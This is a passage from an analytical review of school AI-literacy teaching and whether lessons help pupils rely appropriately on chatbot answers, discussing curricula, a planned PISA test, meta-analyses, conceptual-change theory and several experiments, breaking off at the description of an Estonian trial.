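In the examples for this competence, though, pupils mostly practise checking. In each one, the teacher has already decided what to check, and the pupils have something to check it against. A pupil alone with a chatbot must first decide which of its many statements are worth checking, and the examples give no practice in making that decision.

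Three other competences are relevant to reliance. The first is describing how AI works in a way that corrects common misconceptions, including the belief that AI is always correct. The second is deciding whether a task suits AI at all, and the third is monitoring AI's output during a project to know when to redirect it or take over. Even with these three included, only about a fifth of the list concerns reliance.

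Rowe reports that the final version also puts more weight on deciding when not to use AI. Pupils make that choice before they have an answer to judge.

### What districts and states teach

Courses can be much simpler than the frameworks that guide course writers. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a course that the school district of Charleston, South Carolina, which has about 50,000 students, introduced for the school year starting in August 2026. The district first found in focus groups that students were using AI everywhere but without guidance, and wrote a policy with help from AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers. It then began training teachers and students in middle and high schools, partly online and partly in person.

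The student course uses familiar situations, such as a student asking a chatbot for help with a research paper. The lesson shows that the reply may contain invented studies, presented with complete confidence. The course advises students to "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI, especially for your classwork." It also warns them against giving chatbots personal information.

This course devotes much more of its content to reliance than the Five Big Ideas do, and its research-paper example directly contradicts the idea that a detailed reference must come from a database. But "always verify" applies equally to every factual statement. A student who follows it will catch many errors but must look everything up, which removes much of the reason for asking a chatbot. Many students will probably find this impractical, and the rule doesn't help them choose what to check.

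Ray Knauer, who teaches a high school research class in Charleston, plans to discuss examples of bias and hallucination with his students. He told the reporters that it was difficult to avoid scaring students away from AI without encouraging them to run to it. That balance is close to the aim of calibrated reliance.

In 2024, Utah's board of education became the first in the United States to employ a full-time AI specialist, Matt Winters. He has since led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The training starts with how AI works, to help teachers understand bias, hallucinations, ethical problems and data privacy. Teachers can then learn about particular tools.

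For younger children, Kristina Yamada of the Utah board suggests conversations along the lines of "People can lie. A program can lie. A robot can lie." This is easy to remember and tells children that they may doubt a machine. But it also suggests that a chatbot knows the truth and hides it, when a model that guesses a birthday doesn't know the date. The OECD and European Commission framework instead recommends that pupils examine phrases such as "AI thinks" and work out why they mislead. A seven-year-old may find "a robot can lie" more useful than an explanation of word prediction, but no one has compared the two in the Utah or Charleston programmes that Gecker and Bynum describe.

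For older students, Yamada gives the example of computer code. They can use ChatGPT to write a program, but they need to be able to fix it when it stops working. Learning about reliance is easier with code than with a history essay, because students can see when a program crashes but may not notice a false date.

### The planned PISA test

The first large international test of these skills will be part of PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. Each round of PISA adds an experimental subject to reading, mathematics and science, and in 2029 it will be media and AI literacy. ACER, an Australian research organisation, will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. According to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*, the field trial will take place in 2028, a year before the main survey.

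The test is still being designed. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a first draft of the plan, which the OECD published early that year and expects to revise. The draft divides media and AI literacy into five competences. The one most closely related to reliance is "analyse and evaluate", the ability to assess the purpose, bias, relevance and credibility of material made by people or by AI. The expert group recommends giving it a quarter of the testing time. Chatbot answers would get only part of that quarter, since the competence also includes recognising advertisements, checking photographs and comparing headlines with their stories.

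Some of the tasks proposed in the draft could measure calibrated reliance. In one, students decide whether different kinds of digital content are safe to accept or whether there are good reasons to question them. In another, they separate accurate replies from erroneous or manipulative ones in a text generator's output. If the final test includes enough accurate replies and records how students treat them, researchers could calculate discrimination and the acceptance threshold for tens of thousands of teenagers.

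Other parts of the draft focus on scepticism alone, with students expected to question the accuracy of media messages and verify their claims. The descriptions of low, intermediate and high performance in this competence cover checking claims and spotting bias more effectively, but not recognising when an answer is sound. A scoring scheme based on those descriptions could reward a student who doubts everything.

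Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recognise that what students say in a test may differ from what they do. A multiple-choice question about an abstract situation can prompt a reflection the student would never have had at home. They therefore plan longer tasks in a simulated environment, where students choose what to do with a browser, a chat program and other tools. These tasks could show whether a student opens a second source unprompted, which few classroom tests record.

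Even a well-designed PISA test would provide little evidence of whether lessons work. Its questionnaire may ask students how much teaching about media and AI they have had, and researchers could then compare the answers with test scores. But schools that teach AI literacy are likely to differ from other schools in funding, staff and equipment, and any of these differences could explain higher scores among their students.

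### What the average effect means

Evidence on the lessons themselves comes from evaluations of individual courses. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*, combines 57 results from 16 articles. The average effect is g = 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.548 to 1.236).

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread of scores:

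g = J × (average of the taught group − average of the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. Suppose 30 pupils take a course and average 14 out of 20, while 30 similar pupils who did not take it average 11. If the standard deviation is 3.3 points, the difference is 0.91 standard deviations. J is about 0.99 for groups of this size, so g is 0.90.

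If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.892 means that the average taught pupil scores higher than about 81% of untaught pupils, with a confidence interval of 71% to 89%. This is a large effect by the usual conventions in education and psychology.

However, g can be calculated from any kind of score, so the same value can mean quite different things. The outcome might be a test of how machine learning works, a questionnaire on which pupils rate their own understanding, or the share of wrong chatbot answers that pupils reject. On the last measure, a course that only made pupils more sceptical in general would get a high g. The average combines 57 results under the heading of AI literacy and does not separate tested knowledge, self-rated knowledge and behaviour.

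Interpreting g depends as much on the comparison as on the outcome measured. Some evaluations compare pupils who took a course with pupils who did not. Others compare the same pupils before and after the course, so the difference also includes the effects of anything else that happened in between, such as practice with the test questions. Researchers can calculate g for either design, so readers can't tell from its size which one was used. Pupils also tend to do well on tests that use the vocabulary of a lesson they have just had. A large g on such a test shows that they learned the lesson, but a pupil who can define "hallucination" correctly can still copy a model's false claim into an essay.

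The meta-analysis found no statistically significant differences by publication type, year or school level. The abstract's conclusion that the courses have consistently positive effects across contexts is too strong for a review of only 16 articles. A comparison between primary and secondary schools, for example, may rest on a handful of studies on each side and could easily miss a real difference. The confidence interval doesn't establish consistency either, because it describes uncertainty about the average effect, not how much results vary between courses.

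An older meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, found almost the same average effect, 0.897, across 64 studies from 2019 to 2023. This agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the recent figure is a fluke. But public chatbots appeared only towards the end of that period, so most of the Korean lessons were probably about other kinds of AI.

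Both averages may also be too high, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which re-examined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of the related research on teaching with AI tools, found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Research on teaching about AI may not have the same bias, but it has grown just as quickly, and a large average from 16 articles is not enough to rule that bias out.

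### A prompting course in detail

For *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) built and evaluated an online module that teaches secondary school pupils to write good prompts, the questions and instructions people type into a chatbot. The team came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan.

Pupils work through three imaginary situations. In the first, they are curious to learn more about cells after a biology lesson. In the second, they have a geography quiz the next day, and in the third, they are struggling with a maths assignment. For each situation, they write a prompt and read the chatbot's reply. A language model then marks the prompt and explains the marks, and pupils can rewrite the prompt and resubmit it. The criteria include stating a clear purpose, giving relevant background and, for the maths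 assignment, not simply asking for the solution.

The module teaches pupils when and how to ask a chatbot questions, but much less about how to judge the reply. Pupils are marked only on their prompts, not on whether they can tell if the chatbot's answer is right. This emphasis is risky because some students already believe that errors come from bad prompts. The message that chatbots have limits did reach at least one pupil, who wrote afterwards that AI "has problems that it doesn't know about".

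The first trial took place in June 2024 in six classrooms in East Asia and produced usable data from 111 pupils. There was no comparison group. Pupils rated the statement "I know how to use AI to help me learn" before and after the activity, and their average rating rose by 10.4%, a statistically significant increase. The 98 pupils who answered six multiple-choice questions both times averaged 4.4 out of 6 each time.

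Xiao and colleagues attribute the flat score to a ceiling effect: pupils had done too well at the start to show progress. That explains part of the result, since the median pupil began with five correct answers. But an average of 4.4 out of 6, or 73%, leaves some room for improvement.

Results were weaker for the pupils' prompts than for the multiple-choice questions. Only 4% of pupils included useful background in their first prompt, and 11% did so in their third. This was the only significant improvement among the four criteria that applied to all three situations, while clarity, relevance and conciseness hardly changed. The improvement had a p-value of 0.039, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four criteria. The situations also differed, and a pupil stuck on homework may have more reason to explain the background than one who is curious about cells.

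For the second trial, the team kept the lessons but replaced the test. Pupils could evidently recognise a good prompt without being able to write one, so the new test had ten true-or-false questions and five open ones, including a task to rewrite a weak prompt. Three of the true-or-false questions and three of the open ones met the team's standard, which required a question to be neither too easy nor too hard and to separate stronger pupils from weaker ones. None of the six original questions had met it. Answers to the new questions were somewhat less consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the old test and a usual minimum of 0.70). The team assessed the questions in this trial but did not report whether pupils had learned more.

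In one of the new questions, pupils see a prompt and the chatbot's reply and decide whether the prompt can produce good material for revising. This is close to judging an answer, but the question is about usefulness, and a reply that is useful for revision can still contain a false statement.

In the first trial, the researchers nearly had the data to measure reliance. Teachers had warned pupils that the automatic grader could make mistakes. When the researchers marked the pupils' final prompts by hand, the grader's verdicts agreed with theirs 92% of the time on average. Its mistakes included marking a prompt about the water cycle as irrelevant because the pupil had asked for a reply in Sanskrit. Pupils were therefore deciding whether to act on AI feedback that was sometimes wrong. If the researchers had also marked the earlier drafts, they could have compared how often pupils followed correct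 and incorrect feedback.

### How many evaluations measured reliance?

One review that DeHoog and Zhu discuss lists four parts of young children's AI literacy that can be assessed: knowledge of AI, understanding of ethics, feelings about AI and use of AI. Reliance could come under use, but a record of how often or how confidently a child uses a chatbot doesn't show whether the child accepts the right answers. According to another review in their synthesis, few studies systematically test even whether young learners understand the concepts.

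Many of the courses gave researchers little chance to observe reliance on a chatbot. Gu and Ericson's review, which ends in July 2024, describes two school studies in which pupils had some hands-on experience with generative tools, one with ChatGPT and the other with the image generator DALL-E. An image is seldom a right or wrong answer to a question, so the DALL-E study could reveal little about whether pupils rely on a chatbot's answers. Newer research may do better. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education by June 2026, but they still describe the evidence on school pupils and their teachers as sparse.

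None of these course evaluations is confirmed to have measured reliance, apart from trials designed specifically to test it. Xiao and colleagues measured prompts, knowledge and confidence. Some of the 16 articles in the 2026 meta-analysis may include a relevant task under a heading such as "AI use" or "critical evaluation", but their average effect on AI literacy doesn't show whether the courses changed which answers pupils accept.

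## Can lessons replace a mistaken idea of how a chatbot works?

A pupil can learn a lot about chatbots without giving up a mistaken idea of what they are. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database can learn the word "hallucination" and still picture a store of facts with a few errors. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, call this kind of learning knowledge enrichment, because the new beliefs fit the concepts the person already has. In conceptual change, people revise the concepts themselves, as when a child who thought the earth was flat comes to think of it as a ball.

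Researchers in science education have studied conceptual change for more than forty years, because pupils come to physics and biology lessons with ideas that persist despite teaching that contradicts them. They disagree about why these ideas persist, and each explanation favours a different kind of lesson. The main theories are all older than public chatbots, so any predictions about chatbot lessons have to be inferred from them.

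### Dissatisfaction with the old idea

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, took their theory from the philosophy of science. Scientists seldom abandon a central theory over one failed prediction. They abandon it when it has produced problems it can't solve and a rival looks able to solve them. Posner and colleagues argue that students are rational in much the same way. Usually students assimilate, which means that they use the ideas they already have to deal with something new. Replacing or reorganising a central idea, which the paper calls accommodation, is harder and usually requires four conditions:

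1. The student is dissatisfied with the existing idea.
2. The new idea is intelligible, so the student can work out what the world would be like if it were true.
3. The new idea is plausible, which means that it seems able to solve the old idea's problems and fits what else the student knows.
4. The new idea is fruitful, in that it leads to further insights.

Dissatisfaction with an idea usually begins with an anomaly, something the student tries and fails to make sense of. But many anomalies have no effect. An anomaly causes dissatisfaction only if students understand why it conflicts with their idea, believe they need to resolve the conflict, care about being consistent, and find that adjusting the old idea doesn't help.

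The researchers saw such patches when they interviewed students and instructors about Einstein's special theory of relativity. One tutor accepted that a moving rod measures shorter, but felt that the rod itself had not changed, only the way he was looking at it. He had kept the fixed lengths of Newton's physics and made Einstein's result fit them.

A teacher who shows a class an invented journal article faces the same difficulty. The article counts against the idea of a database only for pupils who see why a database could not have produced it. The others can decide that the program searched, found nothing and made something up, which is how some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's engineering students explained false answers. A better demonstration would be to have pupils ask for the same obscure birthday three times. If they get three different dates, as Kalai and colleagues did, the result is harder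 to explain by a store that holds one date. Pupils could still suppose that the chatbot consulted a different website each time, so the teacher needs to ask how they explain the result and then test their explanations, for example by repeating the question with web search switched off.

Making the new idea plausible may be harder than making pupils dissatisfied with the old one. "It predicts the next word" is easy to understand, but hard to believe of a program that has just explained photosynthesis clearly. Posner and colleagues describe a similar problem with relativity, where each of Einstein's two postulates makes sense separately but it is hard to imagine a world in which both are true. A pupil who can't see how prediction could produce good answers may use it to explain only the bad ones, and still believe the good ones come from a database.

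The correct idea could most improve how pupils rely on chatbots by being fruitful, meaning useful in practice. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words gives pupils a reason to check rare details first, but a lesson that stops at "it only predicts words" leaves out that implication.

### Blended models, wrong categories and loose pieces

Children who hear that the earth is round do not always give up the idea that it is flat. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, found that some combine the two. They may imagine a hollow sphere with people living on flat ground inside it, or a flattened sphere. The researchers call these synthetic models because each reconciles what adults have said with something the child takes for granted. A companion paper, *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994), calls these assumptions presuppositions and gives the example that unsupported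 objects fall down. A child who assumes this has good reason to doubt that anyone could live on the underside of a ball. On this theory, children understand that the earth is a sphere only once they have reinterpreted the presuppositions behind their first model.

The database idea may also depend on an assumption, that nobody can give a specific answer unless it was already stored somewhere. This is true of telephone numbers and library books. A pupil who assumes it, and then learns that a chatbot trained on millions of documents, will probably conclude that the documents are inside the chatbot. The survey of American adults found signs of people combining the two ideas in this way. Lessons about training data could make this more common if they don't address the assumption. One way to challenge it would be to ask a chatbot for a limerick about the school caretaker's bicycle, which it will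 write even though no database contains that limerick.

The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks the problem lies in how people classify things. As Shtulman and Valcarcel summarise her account, conceptual change moves a concept from one branch of a hierarchy of kinds to another. For example, students often treat energy as a substance, while physicists treat it as a process. Correcting a student's individual beliefs about energy achieves little while the student still thinks of it as a substance, because the student will keep expecting it to behave like other substances.

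A pupil may similarly class chatbots with encyclopaedias and search engines, as things that contain information. Those sources can also be incomplete, out of date or wrong in places, so a warning that chatbots make mistakes gives the pupil no reason to reclassify them. Chi's theory implies that a lesson should teach a different category, perhaps using the word suggestions on a phone keyboard as a familiar example. If a pupil did reclassify chatbots, many of the pupil's expectations about them should change together. But the new category could also mislead, because phone keyboards are very bad at answering factual questions and chatbots are often good at it. A pupil who took the comparison too far would start to reject right answers.

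Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, doubts that learners usually have one coherent idea to replace. In diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" theory, people have many small intuitions, and the situation determines which ones come to mind. One example is "closer means stronger", which works for a campfire but misleads people into thinking that summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun. Researchers who study children's ideas about astronomy also disagree about this. *Children's understanding of the earth's shape* (Kampeza and Ravanis, 2012) contrasts the mental-model account with a fragmentation account.

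Some students' explanations of chatbots look like fragments, such as the engineering student's remark that mixed guessing with recall. If diSessa is right, a pupil could describe word prediction correctly in a test and then treat the same program as a search engine at home, without noticing the contradiction. One striking demonstration would then help less than practice in varied situations, such as a history essay, a worry about a rash and an argument about a footballer's transfer fee.

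Researchers could test these theories against one another by asking pupils a varied set of questions after a lesson, since a single question about how chatbots work can't distinguish between the theories. A pupil with a synthetic model should give answers that are wrong in a consistent way. A pupil who has moved chatbots into a new category should improve on most of the questions at once. A pupil with unconnected pieces of knowledge should give answers that change with the wording and the setting.

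### Texts that name the mistake

Refutation texts are the best-tested method of correcting misconceptions, and one of the cheapest. A refutation text states a common mistake, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. One about chatbots might begin, "Many people think that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. It does not. It builds the answer piece by piece, choosing words that are likely to come next." An ordinary explanatory text would contain only the last of these sentences.

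Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 294 results from 71 articles reporting controlled experiments that compared refutation texts with other texts. Readers of refutation texts held fewer misconceptions afterwards, and the advantage was consistent and statistically significant. The researchers tested 26 features of the texts, readers and studies and found none that changed the size of the advantage. Eighteen of the articles were unpublished, which makes it less likely that the result is due only to journals preferring successful experiments.

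One explanation is that the text brings the mistake and the correction to mind at the same time, so readers notice that they conflict. This creates what Posner and colleagues call dissatisfaction. Another explanation is that the old belief stays in memory, but reading the two together makes the correct one more likely to be the one readers recall later.

The comparison is always with another text, so it measures what naming the mistake adds, not the whole effect of teaching. Danielson and colleagues note that the method can reliably change single propositions, such as a belief about the safety of genetically modified food, but that many researchers doubt whether this counts as conceptual change. Asterhan and Resnick (2019), in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change*, describe the evidence for its effect on robust, complex misconceptions as mixed.

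The belief that a chatbot looks up the exact answer is a single claim, so it should be fairly easy to correct. A pupil who gives it up may still have no idea what the chatbot does instead. Even so, schools could add a refutation to existing lessons with very little extra work. The Charleston course, as the Associated Press describes it, gives the example of invented studies but does not explicitly refute the idea that a chatbot looks up answers in a database.

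### What happens to the old idea

People who learn a correct theory may keep the mistaken one as well. Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Childhood intuition matches science on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," and conflicts with it on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth."

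Averaged across the ten subjects tested, students were right about 84% of the statements where science and intuition agree and 63% of those where they conflict. They also took longer over the conflicting statements, about 3.8 seconds compared with 3.3. Some of the errors occurred because many students never learned the science. They were right only 47% of the time on the conflicting statements about evolution and 50% on those about mechanics, roughly what guessing would achieve. The delay is better evidence that old ideas survive, because in nine of the ten subjects students were slower on conflicting statements even when they answered correctly, which suggests they still had to overcome the wrong answer.

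The full 2012 paper reports the same kind of test with 150 students, according to Scientific American. It concludes that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", as quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*.

Teaching can change whether people rely on a scientific idea or a mistaken one. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024), 138 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial explained the science and refuted a common misconception. For example, the tutorial on life refuted the belief that living things are the things that move by themselves. It used the examples of algae, which are alive but don't appear to move by themselves, and comets, which appear to move by themselves but aren't alive.

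Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92% in the taught subject, much more than in the untaught subject. They also became faster, but by about as much in the untaught subject, so the speed gain came from practice rather than the tutorial. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found a similar pattern in primary school children, whose accuracy rose from 65% to 75% with no gain in speed.

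If ideas about chatbots behave the same way, a short lesson could improve pupils' answers in class while the database idea still came to mind first. A delay of half a second is trivial for someone reading a chatbot's reply, but a pupil in a hurry might act on the database idea and never recall what the lesson taught.

But ideas about chatbots may be easier to displace than ideas about life and matter, which children form over years of watching and handling things. A pupil's idea of a chatbot is at most a few years old and may come from using search engines. Researchers could settle the question with Shtulman and his colleagues' method, by having pupils judge, under time pressure, statements such as "A chatbot can give a date that appears in no document."

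### Training a tiny language model

*The Little Language Machine* is a standalone browser tool that lets students train a language model themselves. They choose or upload text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare's works, pick a model size and start the training. The model has only a few million adjustable numbers, so it trains on an ordinary laptop. At first it produces random characters, but within minutes its text becomes increasingly coherent. Students can prompt it at any point to check its progress.

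*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a trial of the tool in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. Students answered open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text. They then did a homework task with the tool, wrote a short reflection on what they had seen and answered the same questions again. This took one week, and 162 students completed every part and agreed to be included in the research.

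The share of students who blamed training data for errors rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had failed to search the web or had mistranslated English results into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. (Some chatbots now do search the web, so the first is not always a misconception.) These are large changes for one piece of homework, but more than 60% of the students still did not cite training data, and Pope and Tedre acknowledge that the activity does not give students a complete model of how a chatbot works.

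The researchers tested the increase with a two-proportion z-test, which assumes that the answers before and after came from different people. They came from the same 162 students, so the right tool is McNemar's test, which uses only those who changed their answer. If *b* students began to cite training data and *c* students stopped, then

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The paper doesn't report *b* and *c*, the numbers of students who changed their answers in each direction, but its percentages limit them. About 21 students cited training data at first and about 62 did so at the end. The value of z is lowest if all 21 stopped and 62 others began, and even then it is 41 ÷ √83, or 4.5. The conclusion that answers changed therefore holds despite the wrong test.

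The reason they changed is much less certain. The course had not yet taught machine learning, which rules out lectures as an explanation. But no comparison group answered the questions twice without training a model, and over the week some students may have looked up the answer or discussed it with friends, particularly since the first test had just drawn their attention to the question.

The tool also hinted at the explanation many students later gave. An indicator shows whether the collection of text is large enough for the chosen model, and an automatic evaluation prompts students to think about how the data and training time affect the output. Afterwards, many students wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. This accurately describes the model they had just trained, but it is a poor description of a commercial chatbot, which has trained on a vast amount of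 text and makes mistakes for other reasons as well.

A student who applies the lesson literally could conclude that a chatbot with enough data should not make mistakes. This would be what Vosniadou and Brewer call a synthetic model, a mixture of what the exercise showed and what the student already assumed about large stores of information. The test can't detect this because the researchers counted an explanation as an improvement if it mentioned data at all. A follow-up question would help, such as whether a model trained on every document on the internet could still give a false birthday. The students also did not judge any chatbot answers, so the study shows that their explanations changed but not whether their reliance did.

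### A companion or a machine

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and Stanford measured both beliefs and reliance. They first randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three videos explained how language models learn from data. One then presented them as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

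Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video rated cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, such as having free will, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. People who had watched the machine video did not give lower ratings than those who had watched nothing. A short video could evidently raise people's estimates of a chatbot's mental capacities more easily than lower them, perhaps because the emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale.

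The companion group attributed more of a mind to language models than the group that had watched the tool video, but it did not trust their output more. It rated its trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for the tool group.

In the second experiment, nine months later, 604 adults watched either the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half also contradicted themselves, and the researchers made these right exactly as often as the consistent ones. For example, one correct reply stated that Brazil does not hold more than two thirds of South America's population, then stated a few sentences later that it does.

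The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but none of the videos changed overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video.

The machine video did have a narrower effect. All groups agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves, but the drop was larger for people who had watched that video, from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for contradictory ones, compared with 85% to 62% across all participants. Noticing contradictions is a good habit in ordinary use, since a reply that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement. It didn't help people choose the right answer in this experiment because the researchers had made contradiction and correctness unrelated, with accuracy at 45% for both kinds of answer.

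Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones by other means either. They agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which corresponds to a d' of about −0.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction makes sense. The questions were outside common knowledge, and several had surprising correct answers, so the wrong answers may have sounded more natural. A video about how language models work does not teach the facts needed to judge such answers, such as whether food takes seven or thirty seconds to reach the stomach.

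Chen and colleagues also found that people who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models relied on Theta more. The companion video raised such attributions without raising reliance, but the two results may be compatible because the expected effect on reliance was small. Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with an increase of 0.163 in the log-odds of agreeing with Theta, and the video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first experiment. Even if the belief caused the reliance, a change that small would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points from a starting level of 76%. The experiment could not have detected that increase, because the estimates for each group were uncertain by about five points in either direction.

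The result suggests that a five-minute video changes beliefs too little to have much effect on reliance, but it doesn't prove that beliefs are irrelevant. A course that changed beliefs much more might have a larger effect. The correlation alone isn't enough to establish that, because people who are happy using chatbots may both rate them as clever and follow their answers.

### Playing the part of a language model

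A longer, more active lesson did change behaviour, though not behaviour that exactly fits the definition of reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players choose likely next words, imitate examples of good answers, and then pick the answer that human raters would prefer. A score after each choice shows how well they are learning. Brief explanations between the questions cover hallucination, stereotypes and the techniques a chatbot can use to persuade people.

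The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to influence a decision. One chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money out of people for no particular purpose, and a third recommended certain hotels to someone booking a room. Participants knew the payments were simulated, but the researchers had asked them to behave as if the money were real.

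| | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 76% (41 of 54) | 69% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no stated cause | 32% (11 of 34) | 26% (11 of 42) |
| Recommended hotel | 60% (27 of 45) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59% (79 of 133) | 48% (68 of 141) |

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the LLMimic group, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). A simple comparison of the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.06. The effect was in the same direction in all three situations but was not significant in any of them separately.

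LLMimic reduced donations to a real charity about as much as it reduced payments to a chatbot with no cause. If we assume that people have good reason to accept the charity's request and should refuse the other, signal detection can separate how well they distinguished the two requests (d') from how reluctant they were to agree to either (*c*). After the history video, d' was 1.16 and *c* was −0.12. After LLMimic, d' was 1.14 and *c* was 0.07. Players became harder to persuade but no better at distinguishing the requests, which is the pattern expected from general scepticism. The calculation is only a rough guide because it depends on 22 people who paid the second chatbot and on a judgement about which requests deserve agreement.

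Fan and colleagues recognise that LLMimic may build general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among those who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 compared with $61), though the second comparison includes only 11 people in each group. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, even though they followed its recommendations less often. These findings are suggestive, but they concern how much people gave and how they felt afterwards, while the decision itself shifted in the same direction in every situation.

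It is also unclear whether a better understanding of how chatbots work produced the resistance to persuasion. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did, especially their ability to explain how AI is trained (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4). But neither self-rated literacy nor trust in AI accounted for the difference in persuasion, and trust fell by a similar amount in both groups.

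Self-ratings are a weak measure of whether an idea has changed, so a real change could explain the result even though the ratings don't show one. The direct teaching about persuasion could also explain it. A player who has just written a persuasive message in the role of a language model may recognise the technique when a chatbot asks for money, without knowing anything about next-word prediction. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group the training game without the material on persuasion and another group the material without the game.

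### From a better idea to a better decision

A correct idea of how chatbots work helps people judge a particular answer only if they use it to decide what to check. The idea that a chatbot "was trained on too little data" may help them choose between systems, but not decide which of two sentences in the same reply to check. Pope and Tedre, Chen and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues did not measure whether people had learned to be more suspicious of rare details than of well-known facts.

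A better test would examine whether pupils use their new idea of how a chatbot works when deciding what to check. After a lesson, pupils could read a chatbot's paragraph about the Thirty Years' War and mark the statements they thought most likely to be wrong. The researchers would then see whether pupils picked out the obscure details, whether those details were wrong more often, and whether pupils checked them without being told to. If pupils could explain word prediction but marked statements at random, the lesson would have changed their idea of the chatbot without helping them spot likely errors. If they marked the right statements but never checked them, a clearer explanation of how chatbots work would be unlikely to change that.

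## Do lessons make students reject wrong answers and keep right ones?

Two classroom trials come close to answering this question. In Estonia, students in their last year of school read a short text about ChatGPT and then decided whether to accept its solutions to maths puzzles. They rejected more right answers, but there was no clear change in how many wrong ones they rejected. In France, younger pupils attended a two-hour workshop and then used a chatbot for science exercises. They became choosier about the prompts they used and followed up poor replies more often, but the trial did not directly measure whether they rejected more false answers.

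### How pupils judge a chatbot without a lesson

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for the French trial, which later reused its exercises. In the study, 63 pupils aged 14 and 15, from four schools in south-western France, had an hour to work through six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a precise or vague suggested prompt. Pupils judged the prompt, used it or wrote their own, rated every reply on a three-point scale, and then explained the science in up to three sentences of their own.

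Pupils hardly distinguished good prompts from bad ones. Their average d', which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.19, not significantly above zero. For the chatbot's replies, it was 0.07. Pupils gave one of the top two ratings to 76% of the replies that the researchers considered good and to 71% of those the researchers considered poor.

The second result looks worse than it is. Replies were classed as poor if they were vague, circular or limited to an isolated fact, so they could still be true. The researchers counted the middle rating as approval, even though it also described a reply as general or incomplete. A pupil who correctly gave the middle rating to a vague reply was therefore counted as having been misled.

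Pupils used 85% of the suggested prompts they considered good, but also 76% of those they considered bad. The alternative was to write their own prompt, which produced a good reply 39% of the time, compared with 31% for the vague suggestions and 84% for the precise ones. Pupils who spotted a bad prompt therefore gained little if they couldn't write a better one.

Pupils could also have improved a poor reply by asking follow-up questions, but only 14 of the 63 asked any. On average, pupils explained about half of the problems correctly. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. When students followed correct guidance, they still got the question wrong about as often as they got it right (66 times and 65 times).

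### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this question most directly in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They invited 72 Estonian schools, ten of which took part, and analysed the results of 36 students aged 18 or 19. They ran the experiment online in October 2024 and told students it was about motivation, so that students would not guess its purpose and adjust their behaviour.

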